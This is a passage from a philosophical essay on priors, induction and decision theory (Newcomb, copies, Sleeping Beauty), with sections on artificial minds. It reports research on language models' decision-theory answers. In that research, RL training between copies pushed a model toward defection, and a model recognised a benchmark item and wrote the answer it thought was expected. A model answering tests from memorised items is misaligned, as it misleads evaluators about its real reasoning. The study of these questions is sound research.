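| No tosses | 1/2 = 0.500 | 50/100 = 0.500 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 8/12 = 0.667 | 57/110 = 0.518 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 701/1,002 = 0.700 | 750/1,100 = 0.682 |

The second person starts out much more confident that the coin is nearly fair, so ten tosses hardly change her estimate. After a thousand, the gap between their estimates has shrunk from about 0.15 to about 0.02.

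David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two reasoners follow Bayes' rule, receive the same endless stream of evidence, and agree at the start about which outcomes have zero probability, including outcomes that involve the whole stream. Then each is certain in advance that the gap between their credences about the rest of the stream will shrink toward zero.

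The theorem gives no date by which this will happen, which is a serious limitation for minds that have to act now. Someone with a Beta(1,000,000, 1,000,000) prior would have a credence of only 0.5001 in heads after seeing 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and for any date there is a prior strong enough to delay convergence past it.

It also doesn't guarantee agreement on questions that the stream of evidence doesn't bear on. The man who believes in a secret committee can agree with an astronomer about what every future photograph of space will show, yet the two may never come closer to agreeing on whether the committee exists.

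### Reasoners who expect patterns to reverse

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which introduced his virtuous circle, also introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2040, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. A man who expects all emeralds to be grue therefore expects those first examined from 2040 on to be blue, and he can say that he is only projecting the pattern he has seen.

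Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. This answers the natural complaint that only "grue" mentions a date. If the man's language starts with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, he would define a green thing as one that is grue if people first examine it before 2040 and bleen if they don't.

As with Ruth and Omar's ravens, both hypotheses fit all the evidence available before the crucial date equally well. This is true even if *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* is right that there is an objective fact about whether evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

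Omar's prior had this form, since it singled out the hundred-and-first raven. Another Omar might expect reversals all the time. Someone with a Beta(1,1) prior has a credence of (black ravens seen + 1) / (ravens seen + 2) that the next raven will be black. The second Omar puts the ravens of other colours in the numerator instead, so the more black ones he sees, the less he expects another. Multiplying the credences raven by raven gives each sequence a probability:

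| First three ravens | Beta(1,1) | Second Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black, black | 6/24 | 1/24 |
| Black, black, other | 2/24 | 3/24 |
| Black, other, black | 2/24 | 4/24 |
| Black, other, other | 2/24 | 4/24 |

These four rows add up to 12/24 in each column, and the four sequences that begin with another colour likewise add up to 12/24. Both priors are therefore coherent. After a hundred black ravens, the ordinary reasoner's credence that the next one will be black is 101/102, or about 0.99, and the second Omar's is 1/102, or about 0.01.

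The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to the second Omar and the ordinary reasoner, even though both give every finite sequence a positive probability. The second Omar is certain that the proportion of black ravens will settle at exactly one half in the long run, while the ordinary reasoner gives that outcome a probability of zero.

A little doubt would make a great difference to the second Omar. Suppose he gave a one-in-a-million chance that the Beta(1,1) prior described ravens better than his own. The chance of ten black ravens in a row is 1 in 11 under that prior but 1 in 39,916,800 under his. After seeing ten black ravens, he would have a credence of about 0.78 that the ordinary prior was the better one, and this would soon be close to 1 if he kept seeing black ravens. We could therefore fault him as dogmatic if we required every reasoner to give some probability to other patterns.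 That requirement would go slightly beyond coherence. It would not rule out the first Omar or the believer in grue, who can give the ordinary hypothesis substantial probability without the evidence ever favouring it before the crucial date.

### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, every method of learning does equally well on cases it has not seen. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, after a run of black ravens, the next two could be black and black, black and another colour, another colour and black, or two of another colour. Someone who always predicts black gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 right, and someone who always predicts another colour gets 0, 1, 1 and 2, so both average one.

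The theorem shows only that no method does better than another without some assumption about which worlds are likely. It does not show that Ruth's habits are no better than Omar's, because giving every possible sequence equal weight is itself a prior, and a strange one. A person who held it would be 50 per cent confident that the next raven was black however many black ones she had seen.

Objective Bayesians sometimes recommend spreading credence evenly, but the result depends on what a person spreads it over. Someone who spreads it over complete sequences of raven colors learns nothing about the next raven from the first hundred, even if all of them are black. If she instead spreads it over the possible proportions of black ravens (a Beta(1,1) prior), the same hundred raise her credence that the next raven is black to 0.99.

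### Solomonoff's prior

Most people would say that Omar's hypothesis is too complicated. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into a prior. Imagine a general-purpose computer that runs programs written as strings of 0s and 1s, and treat each program as a hypothesis about the data it would print. Roughly, the prior probability of observing x is:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

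Here p is a program whose output begins with x, length(p) is its number of bits, and Σ sums over all such programs. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. "Black every time" needs only a short program, while "black a hundred times, then white" needs a longer one that specifies where the change comes. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but it could serve as an ideal.

The lengths depend on the computer. Suppose that on one machine "black every time" takes 20 bits and the reversal takes 50. The first is then 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as the second. On another machine, whose basic instructions suit reversals, the reversal still takes 50 bits, but "black every time" needs a 100-bit translator and so takes 120. The reversal is now 2⁷⁰ times as likely. Changing machines has altered the relative weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. In general, a translator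 of c bits can alter a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ.

Defenders of the prior point out that c stays fixed as evidence accumulates. If one hypothesis correctly predicts a series of yes-or-no observations and its rival treats them as coin tosses, each observation doubles the odds in favour of the first, so a hundred observations cancel a prior disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰. But the evidence so far can't separate two hypotheses that have made the same predictions, such as green and grue, and the choice of machine matters most in these cases. Choosing the simplest machine doesn't solve the problem, because a machine's simplicity is measured relative to another machine, much as "green" is simple in one language and complicated in another.

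Every reasoner may still be required to prefer simple hypotheses, as Ruth does. If so, the requirement is substantive, and Solomonoff's mathematics makes it precise without showing why anyone must accept it. Justifying it without assuming that the world is orderly would mean solving the old problem of induction.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians share a prior, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

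Suppose Anna and Ben both start out thinking a hidden number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The claim is that the number is 1 or 4, and it is in fact 1.

1. Anna learns that the number is 1 or 2, so her credence in the claim is 1/2. Ben learns that it isn't 4, so his is 1/3.
2. Each knows what kind of clue the other received, and they announce their credences. Anna's tells Ben nothing, because she would also have said 1/2 if she had learned that the number was 3 or 4.
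3. From Ben's credence, Anna infers that the number isn't 4. This doesn't change her credence, and she says 1/2 again.
4. If the number had been 3, Anna would now have known it and said 0. So Ben rules out 3, and his credence rises to 1/2.

Two people who share a prior end up agreeing without describing their evidence, because each treats the other's credence as a clue to what the other has seen. Ruth and Omar can keep announcing their credences without converging, because they have no shared prior with which to interpret them. Under the theorem, their disagreement therefore looks reasonable if and only if it is reasonable to have different priors.

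### Hanson on where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson argues that priors can't differ so freely. In the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he asks readers to suppose that someone used a probe to change their brain at random a few minutes ago. A person who learned this would have reason to distrust the resulting beliefs. Hanson applies the same reasoning to every prior, since every prior has an origin.

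Hanson makes the formal argument in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He gives each reasoner a "pre-prior", which includes credences about how everyone got their priors, and requires the prior and pre-prior to be consistent. A reasoner who meets this condition must believe that her prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different too. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains that, under this condition, she should treat the details of her own creation like evidence on which she has updated.

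Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that a coin tossed when they were born determined who got which prior. The toss had nothing to do with ravens, so it can't have made one prior a better guide to the next bird. A reasoner who met Hanson's condition would have the same expectations about ravens however the coin landed, so she could not end up at 0.952 after heads and 0.048 after tails. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. To keep her prior, Ruth must believe that the process that produced it tracked the truth better than the one that produced Omar's. They would then be arguing about an ordinary matter of fact, such as how evolution shaped their expectations.

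A person can reject Hanson's condition without obvious absurdity. She might say that if she had grown up in the Dark Ages, she would have had crazy beliefs and been wrong. The condition requires her to treat her actual upbringing as evidence for her present beliefs, and she isn't doing that.

Schoenfield's permissivism also conflicts with Hanson's condition. She considers a woman who believes in God and learns that she finds the arguments convincing only because of the community she grew up in. If she had grown up elsewhere, she would have become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield thinks the woman may keep her belief, assuming that both views are rational responses to the evidence. The woman should worry only if her upbringing might have made her belief irrational. Schoenfield argues that requiring her to set her reasoning aside and still find her belief likely to be true would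 rule out every permissive belief. Even a perfectly rational man who considered the question alone in a cave could not meet this requirement if he knew that both answers were rational.

That is a good argument for anyone who already accepts permissivism, but someone who finds Hanson's coin toss persuasive will count it against permissivism. Schoenfield herself says a person should refuse a pill that would change her standards, yet needn't worry if she finds out she has already taken one. This is hard to accept when the person knows the pill was chosen at random. But Hanson's condition requires a pre-prior, which must also have come from somewhere, and he can't appeal to a neutral one that every reasoner starts with.

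### A prior chosen by a designer

Humans know only roughly where their priors came from, but an artificial mind might be able to look it up. Suppose a designer could give a mind a credence of 0.9 or 0.1 in some claim and chose 0.9. Suppose too that, leaving this choice aside, the mind would consider the claim as likely as not. By Hanson's condition, the credence it should now have depends on why the designer chose 0.9:

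- If she tossed a coin, it should be 0.5.
- If she chose 0.9 because customers prefer confident products, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, it should again be 0.5.
- If she investigated the claim by a method that is right 80 per cent of the time, it should be 0.8, which is still less than she installed.

Schoenfield's view is more lenient. If the designer would have installed only rational standards, the mind needn't lose confidence when it learns that she might have chosen different ones. Schoenfield worries more about beliefs that people acquire late, such as those a philosophy student picks up at graduate school, because they may conflict with standards the person already had. Likewise, a mature mind would have more reason to doubt a single belief that its designer had altered than a whole outlook she had given it from the start.

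A designer could also choose what the mind believes about her. If she made it confident that she had investigated everything carefully, it could satisfy Hanson's condition with almost any prior. The condition is another coherence requirement, though broader than the usual ones, and a mind can meet it while being badly wrong about its own history. To catch such a mistake, the mind would need evidence about her methods that she had not taught it to dismiss.

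If the designer gave the same prior to a thousand minds, Aumann's theorem would apply to them far better than it does to people. They could settle their differences by exchanging credences, but they would all share any mistake in the prior. In Smith's survey, one reply to a defence of uniqueness is that a community whose members reason differently is less likely to converge on a falsehood. This gives a designer who isn't sure which prior is best a practical reason to give different minds different priors.

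## Rational choice for minds that can be copied and predicted

If the thousand minds that share a designer's prior also ran the same program and faced the same situation, each would know that the others were about to choose as it did. Philosophers have argued for decades about what a person should do in such a case, or when someone has already predicted her choice. Humans seldom face either situation, because even identical twins often choose differently and nobody can reliably predict a stranger's choices.

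A digital person could face both often. Her operator could copy her, offer the copy a choice, see what it does, and then offer her the same choice. AI agents are already partly in this position. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents that deal with one another run on the same language model, partly because users choose from the few most capable models.

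### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

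Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by how likely it is, given that she chooses the action:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So, according to the theory, she should take one box. The same holds for any predictor who is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theory evaluates her action only by what it would cause, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If her credence that it holds the million is q, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is.

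Other cases seem to favour the causal theory. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Evidential theory seems to imply that a man who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion. Yet abstaining can't remove it. Evidential theorists reply that the lesion presumably works by making him want to smoke. Once he has noticed the desire, acting on it gives him no further evidence that he has the lesion.

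In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which says that people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or models it. On this theory, the woman should take one box because the predictor modelled her procedure, and the man can smoke because whether he has the lesion doesn't depend on his procedure.

Even the causal theory can recommend taking one box if the predictor works by running a copy of the person choosing. Suppose a digital person can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her winnings are imaginary, but her choice determines whether the original finds $1,000,000. Let r be her credence that she is the copy, and suppose she cares about the original's money as much as her own. Taking one box then adds r × $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both adds (1 − r)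 × $1,000. She should take one box if r is more than 1/1,001. A human whose predictor relied on a questionnaire would not have this reason to take one box.

### When the other player is a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a forum post about training a language model, has exact copies of the model play for these points:

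| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 for the player | −1 for the player |
| Player defects | 2 for the player | 0 for the player |

Under causal theory, the player should defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. If both copies reason this way, both get 0. The player should cooperate under evidential theory, because exact copies with the same information will almost certainly choose alike, and each gets 1 if both cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box.

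Copies that have had different experiences might not always make the same choice. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating has an expected value of s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and defecting has an expected value of 2(1 − s). Under evidential theory, cooperating is then rational only if s is above 0.75.

That calculation assumes that a player who doesn't match does the opposite. Kundu and colleagues instead assume that a player who considers changing her strategy supposes that the other will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise keep the old strategy. If b is 0, the stable outcomes are the usual Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing alone. If b is 1, the players must settle on whichever shared strategy is best for both. With the points above, mutual cooperation is stable whenever b is at least 0.5. An agent that learns only that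 another is "60 per cent similar" would therefore defect under the first assumption and cooperate under the second.

### Sleeping Beauty

Copies and memory resets also affect what a mind should believe. Researchers tell a woman called Beauty that they will put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

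Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, and Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be 1/2. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 awakenings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, which suggests 1/3. The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake, so she seems to learn nothing new by waking.

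Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, tried to settle the matter with the Brier score, the squared penalty for inaccuracy. If Beauty's credence in heads is x, her penalty is (1 − x)² when she wakes after heads and x² each time she wakes after tails. One can add up the penalties from all the awakenings in a run of the experiment, or average them within the run:

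- Summed: ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²), which is lowest when x is 1/3
- Averaged: ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest when x is 1/2

| Credence in heads | Expected penalty if summed | Expected penalty if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

A forum post, *Sleeping Beauty*, extends the result to every measure of accuracy by which people expect their own credences to score best. So the two sides can agree about the coin and about how to measure accuracy, but still disagree about whether to sum or average the scores across awakenings. People who sum care about all the opinions Beauty will hold during the experiment, while people who average care about the opinion she holds now, when she doesn't know which awakening this is. Kierland and Monton think both goals are permissible.

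Kierland and Monton are more definite about duplicates who exist at the same time. Suppose God tosses the coin and, if it lands tails, creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate planet. They think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because someone who wants true beliefs needn't care how accurate other people's beliefs are. They add that the reasoning behind 1/3 has strange results. If tails produced 999 duplicates, Beauty's credence in heads would have to be 1/1,000. People who reasoned this way would also become ever more confident that the world splits into a billion copies every second, even if they started out thinking this very unlikely.

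Their distinction is hard to apply to software. Suppose an operator saves Beauty's state on Sunday and, if the coin lands tails, runs the saved file on Monday and again on Tuesday. She could be one person who wakes twice or two duplicates who run on different days. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. On Kierland and Monton's view, Beauty would need to answer this question before she could know whether 1/3 was permissible, even though the answer has no bearing on how the coin landed.

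Betting doesn't settle the dispute either because, as R. A. Briggs pointed out in 2010, the price Beauty will pay for a bet depends on both her credence and her decision theory. Suppose that at every awakening she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She buys one ticket after heads and two worthless ones after tails, so in the long run she breaks even at a price of about 33 cents. This seems to favour 1/3, but a credence of 1/2 leads to the same price if she reasons evidentially, because she then expects to make the same choice on both days after tails. Her break-even price c satisfies ½(1 − c) = ½(2c). If she reasons evidentially with a credence of 1/3, the equation is ⅓(1 − c) = ⅔(2c), and she will pay only 20 cents, passing up bets that make money on average.

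### Can success decide?

People who take one box usually leave with more money, and they like to ask those who take both, "Why ain'cha rich?" Suppose a hundred people make each choice and the predictor is right about 99 in each group:

| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99 people | 1 person | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | 1 person | 99 people | $11,000 |

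Causal theorists accept these figures, but they compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. A woman who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty never had a million dollars available, so her choice didn't lose it.

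*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises theorists for holding strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without stating an objective measure of performance. It proposes comparing theories by the average utility of following them under an explicit causal model. This would make the comparison precise, but causal theorists can object that the measure favours taking one box because it averages over everyone who makes a given choice. They would hold the contents of the boxes fixed, which favours taking both.

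Following evidential theory can also leave agents worse off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models reproduces a case in which a perfect predictor knows whether a scandal is coming that will cost a company $150 million. He sends the company a letter asking for $100 million in only two situations, when there is no scandal and the company will pay, and when there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential theory recommends paying. Causal and functional theory recommend refusing. If 1 per cent of companies have a scandal, companies that would pay if they got the letter lose an average of $100.5 million (0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million), while companies that would refuse lose an average of $1.5 million.

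In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a case in which a buyer who follows causal theory loses money on average. A seller offers two sealed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. At least one box must be full, so the buyer must think that one of them has at least an even chance of containing $3. Under causal theory, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he should buy it. But whichever box he buys is full only a quarter of the time, so on average he pays $1 for 75 cents. The causal theorist's excuse is weaker here because the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas the woman with the empty box could never have had the million.

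Under causal theory, it can also be rational to stop following the theory. Suppose a woman learns on Monday that a predictor will scan her brain on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. If she can turn herself into someone who takes one box, the change will cause the predictor to fill that box. According to causal theory, she should therefore make the change, and pay up to $979,000 for it. A digital person might only need to edit a file. However, if the predictor had scanned her the week before, changing on Monday would be too late, and under causal theory she should go on taking both boxes. Her new rule would therefore have to depend on when each predictor scanned her.

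Derek Parfit argued that a theory can be true even if it implies that people should not follow it. If a robber is threatening a man's family to make him open a safe, it may be rational for the man to take a drug that makes him too irrational for threats to work on him. His behaviour after taking the drug is still irrational. A predictor could equally reward only people who believed causal decision theory, and every other theory would then imply that people should convert to it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by testing theories only on problems where the payoff depends on what people do or would do, not on how they decide. A causal theorist can object that this restriction still counts Newcomb's problem as fair, although its predictor rewards a disposition and the choice itself does not affect that reward.

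Developers who train AI systems also have to decide how to score the systems' answers. In the experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the language model Kimi K2.6 gave 16 answers each time it faced a game between copies. Each answer's score was the average number of points it earned against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages −1/15, while a defector averages 16/15. Training therefore pushed the model towards defection, even though each answer would earn 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

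After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal theory correct. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way. The set-up was meant to make the effect easy to observe, and according to the post, more general training might push much less strongly towards causal reasoning. Scoring each group by its total points would have rewarded cooperation, so what training selects for depends on whose points are rewarded.

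### How philosophers and language models answer

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives professional philosophers' answers from 2020, leaving out people who skipped a question or didn't know enough about it:

| Problem | Answers | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box 31%, two boxes 39% | 31% | 1,071 |
| Sleeping Beauty | One-third 28%, one-half 19% | 54% | 429 |

Specialists favour taking two boxes much more strongly. According to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists chose both boxes and 21 per cent chose one. Studying the problem may reveal the strength of the causal argument, or people who already find it convincing may be more likely to enter the field. In 1974, by contrast, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem said they would take one box. According to a review of the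 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick's students and friends split almost evenly, and most thought the answer was obvious.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing how language models handle such problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. The first kind includes questions about what causal theory would recommend in a given case. Models that answered more of the first kind correctly tended to agree more with evidential theory on the attitude questions. Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and both accuracy and agreement with evidential theory rose when a model reasoned more before answering.

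More capable models may really be moving towards functional theory, which gives the same answers as evidential theory on most of the attitude questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5 worked out what functional theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 12 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory gave different answers, and in 10 of those it chose functional theory's answer. The post about Kimi reports tests in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional theory as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100.

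These answers may depend heavily on what the models have read. In the case of the letter and the scandal, Mythos 5 recognised the problem, named the paper it came from, and wrote down the answer it thought was expected. Some questions also measure more than a preference between theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her program will behave as causal theory recommends. The scoring counts "no" as favouring causal theory, but someone could say no for other reasons.

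An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), found that seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem and answered 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A follow-up question set the large prize at $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one box is then worth about $991 by the evidential calculation and both are worth about $1,010. Only two models switched to two boxes. Grok 4 calculated that two boxes were worth more but still took one, so its answer didn't follow from evidential theory. The test included only a few questions, and its author warned that the wording might have influenced the answers.

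Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told the models how similar the other player was and collected ten answers at each level of similarity. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never cooperated above that.

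In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own gain and seldom the good of both players, which suggests that many cooperated for roughly evidential reasons. But some models cooperated even when the similarity score was random noise, or when they learned only that a score existed. Good reasoning about copies would start by checking whether the score was informative.

### Separating circumstances from intuitions

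A human who defects and a digital person who cooperates may be following the same theory. Suppose the human's partner is a stranger who matches the human's choice half the time, and the digital person's partner is her exact copy. Under evidential theory, with the points above, cooperating is worth 0 to the human and defecting is worth 1, so the human should defect, while the digital person should cooperate. Causal theory implies that both should defect, but it can imply that a digital person who might be the predictor's copy should take one box while a human should take two. Each theory applies one standard to every mind, and its recommendations differ because the situations differ.

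To test for a real difference in intuition, we would have to give both minds the same problem, credences and goals, and see whether they still disagreed. Humans already disagree about Newcomb's problem under these conditions, so the dispute doesn't depend on unusual minds.

Digital people who grew up among reliable predictors might all find it obvious that they should take one box, because they would have seen many people do so and get rich. But human causal theorists already accept that people who take one box get rich, so this experience would not resolve the disagreement. It might still make digital people's intuitions more reliable in one respect. Humans often find it hard to believe in the predictor, and some may take both boxes because they are imagining an unreliable one. Digital people would be less likely to make that mistake, though they could still disagree about whether to compare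 the winnings of everyone who makes a given choice or only those of people whose boxes have the same contents.

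## What could show one way of reasoning to be better than another

In Newcomb's problem, both sides know who gets rich but disagree about what the winnings prove. A similar disagreement arises over beliefs, though these seem easier to judge because Ruth and Omar can look at the next raven. If Ruth is right about a thousand birds, most people would say she has shown that her way of reasoning is better. But they are assuming that past success is a reason to expect more success, and Omar denies this.

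### Hume and the tortoise

Much of what people believe goes beyond anything they have perceived. Salmon's examples in *The Problem of Induction* include the beliefs that a glacier once covered much of North America, that the sun still exists at night, and that the tides will rise tomorrow. David Hume asked what argument supports such beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument would have to show that a day without tides is contradictory, which it isn't. A probable argument would start from experience, such as the fact that the tides have always risen, but it could reach a conclusion about tomorrow only by assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hume accepted that people draw such conclusions all the time, but he wanted to know what they base them on.

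Deduction has a similar problem, which Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, raised in 1895. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down an argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks why he should accept Z given all three premises, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still wants more.

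Achilles keeps adding the rule as another premise, but a reasoner has to follow a rule, not just believe that it is valid. No argument can therefore persuade a mind that doesn't already follow some rule. The Tortoise may still be mistaken, because someone might be right to follow a rule without having any argument for it. But then defenders of the rule need to explain what makes following it right.

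### Arguments that use the rule they defend

A rule-circular argument for a rule of inference uses that rule. Unlike an argument that has its conclusion among its premises, it could turn out badly for the rule it is meant to support. Suppose Ruth and Omar have each made a hundred predictions:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Expect what has usually happened | Expect the opposite of what has usually happened |
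| Record | 80 right, 20 wrong | 20 right, 80 wrong |
| What the rule implies about its next prediction | It will be right, because it usually has been | It will be right, because it usually hasn't been |

Philosophers call Omar's rule counter-induction. Both arguments start from true premises and apply their rules correctly, so if Ruth can defend induction this way, Omar can defend counter-induction too.

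If Ruth's rule started to fail most of the time, then by that rule she should stop trusting it. Omar should stop trusting his rule, by its own standard, if it started to succeed, so he can rely on it consistently only while it has a bad record. That seems like a serious flaw to anyone who wants true beliefs, but Omar sees a bad record as a reason to trust the rule.

In papers from the early 2000s, Paul Boghossian, the critic of relativism, tried to separate good rule-circular arguments from bad ones. He proposed that following certain rules is part of understanding a word. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that lets someone infer "The shop is shut" from "If it is Sunday, the shop is shut" and "It is Sunday". A person with no tendency to make such inferences would arguably not understand "if". Boghossian concluded that thinkers are entitled to use the rule before they have any argument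 for it, and can then use it in an argument for the rule itself.

The proposal needs a restriction, because people can invent words with bad rules. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk". For any claims P and Q, its rules allow one to infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". Anyone who could rely on these rules could prove that the moon is made of cheese from the fact that ravens are black. Boghossian therefore allowed only rules that belong to genuine concepts without this kind of defect.

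Understanding "if" probably doesn't require accepting modus ponens. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee offered a counterexample to the rule. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But Carter was second in the polls, so this seems false. McGee may have been wrong about the example, but he clearly understood "if".

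The proposal doesn't extend easily to induction, which matters more for the dispute between Ruth and Omar. Omar understands "raven", "black" and "next" as well as Ruth does, and they can disagree about the next bird only because they mean the same things by these words. Even if the meanings of her words entitle Ruth to her deductions, they don't entitle her to expect long runs to continue.

### Methods without which nothing would work

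Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, hold that thinkers are rationally required to engage in certain projects. Making sense of the world is a plausible example. They argue that a thinker is justified in using a method for such a project when "if it doesn't work, nothing will". Suppose someone can make sense of what she sees only by looking for the best explanation of it. If that method fails, she was going to fail anyway, so she has no reason to hold back from using it.

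The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction by arguing that it will succeed if any method can. Suppose the proportion of ravens that are black settles towards some value as people see more ravens. Someone who always guesses that the true value is the proportion seen so far will eventually get as close to it as she likes and stay that close. If the proportion never settles, there is no value for any method to find.

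But other methods have the same guarantee. Suppose a man takes the proportion of black ravens he has seen and subtracts 95 divided by the number of ravens:

| Ravens seen, all black | Ruth's estimate | The man's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9905 |

His correction shrinks towards zero, so he will also eventually find the true value if there is one. Yet after a hundred ravens he agrees with Omar. Reichenbach's argument doesn't show which of them to believe at that point, and a bigger correction could delay agreement for as long as anyone liked.

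Enoch and Schechter need not rely on this example, but their general account raises two questions about unfamiliar minds. One is why a mind that cares only about whether someone presses a red button would be rationally required to take up the project of making sense of the world. That would be a substantive requirement of the kind relativists reject, and an argument based on what the project needs can't also show that the mind must take it up.

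The other question is whether different minds need different methods. Mikayla Kelley defends a less pragmatic version of the view, on which a method is justified if it is indispensable to successful inquiry "for creatures like us". She uses it to defend belief in irreducible facts about reasons. An artificial mind built differently might not need every method that humans need, and might need others. A universalist could accept this, since the same principle would justify each mind's methods. But the principle wouldn't show that either mind reasoned better than the other.

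Reichenbach's argument also has a gap, because another method could work even if induction about ravens fails. In a world where long runs usually break, Omar's method would work and Ruth's would not. A better argument is that Ruth could keep a record of methods as well as ravens, and start to follow Omar if she saw that he kept being right.

### Meta-induction

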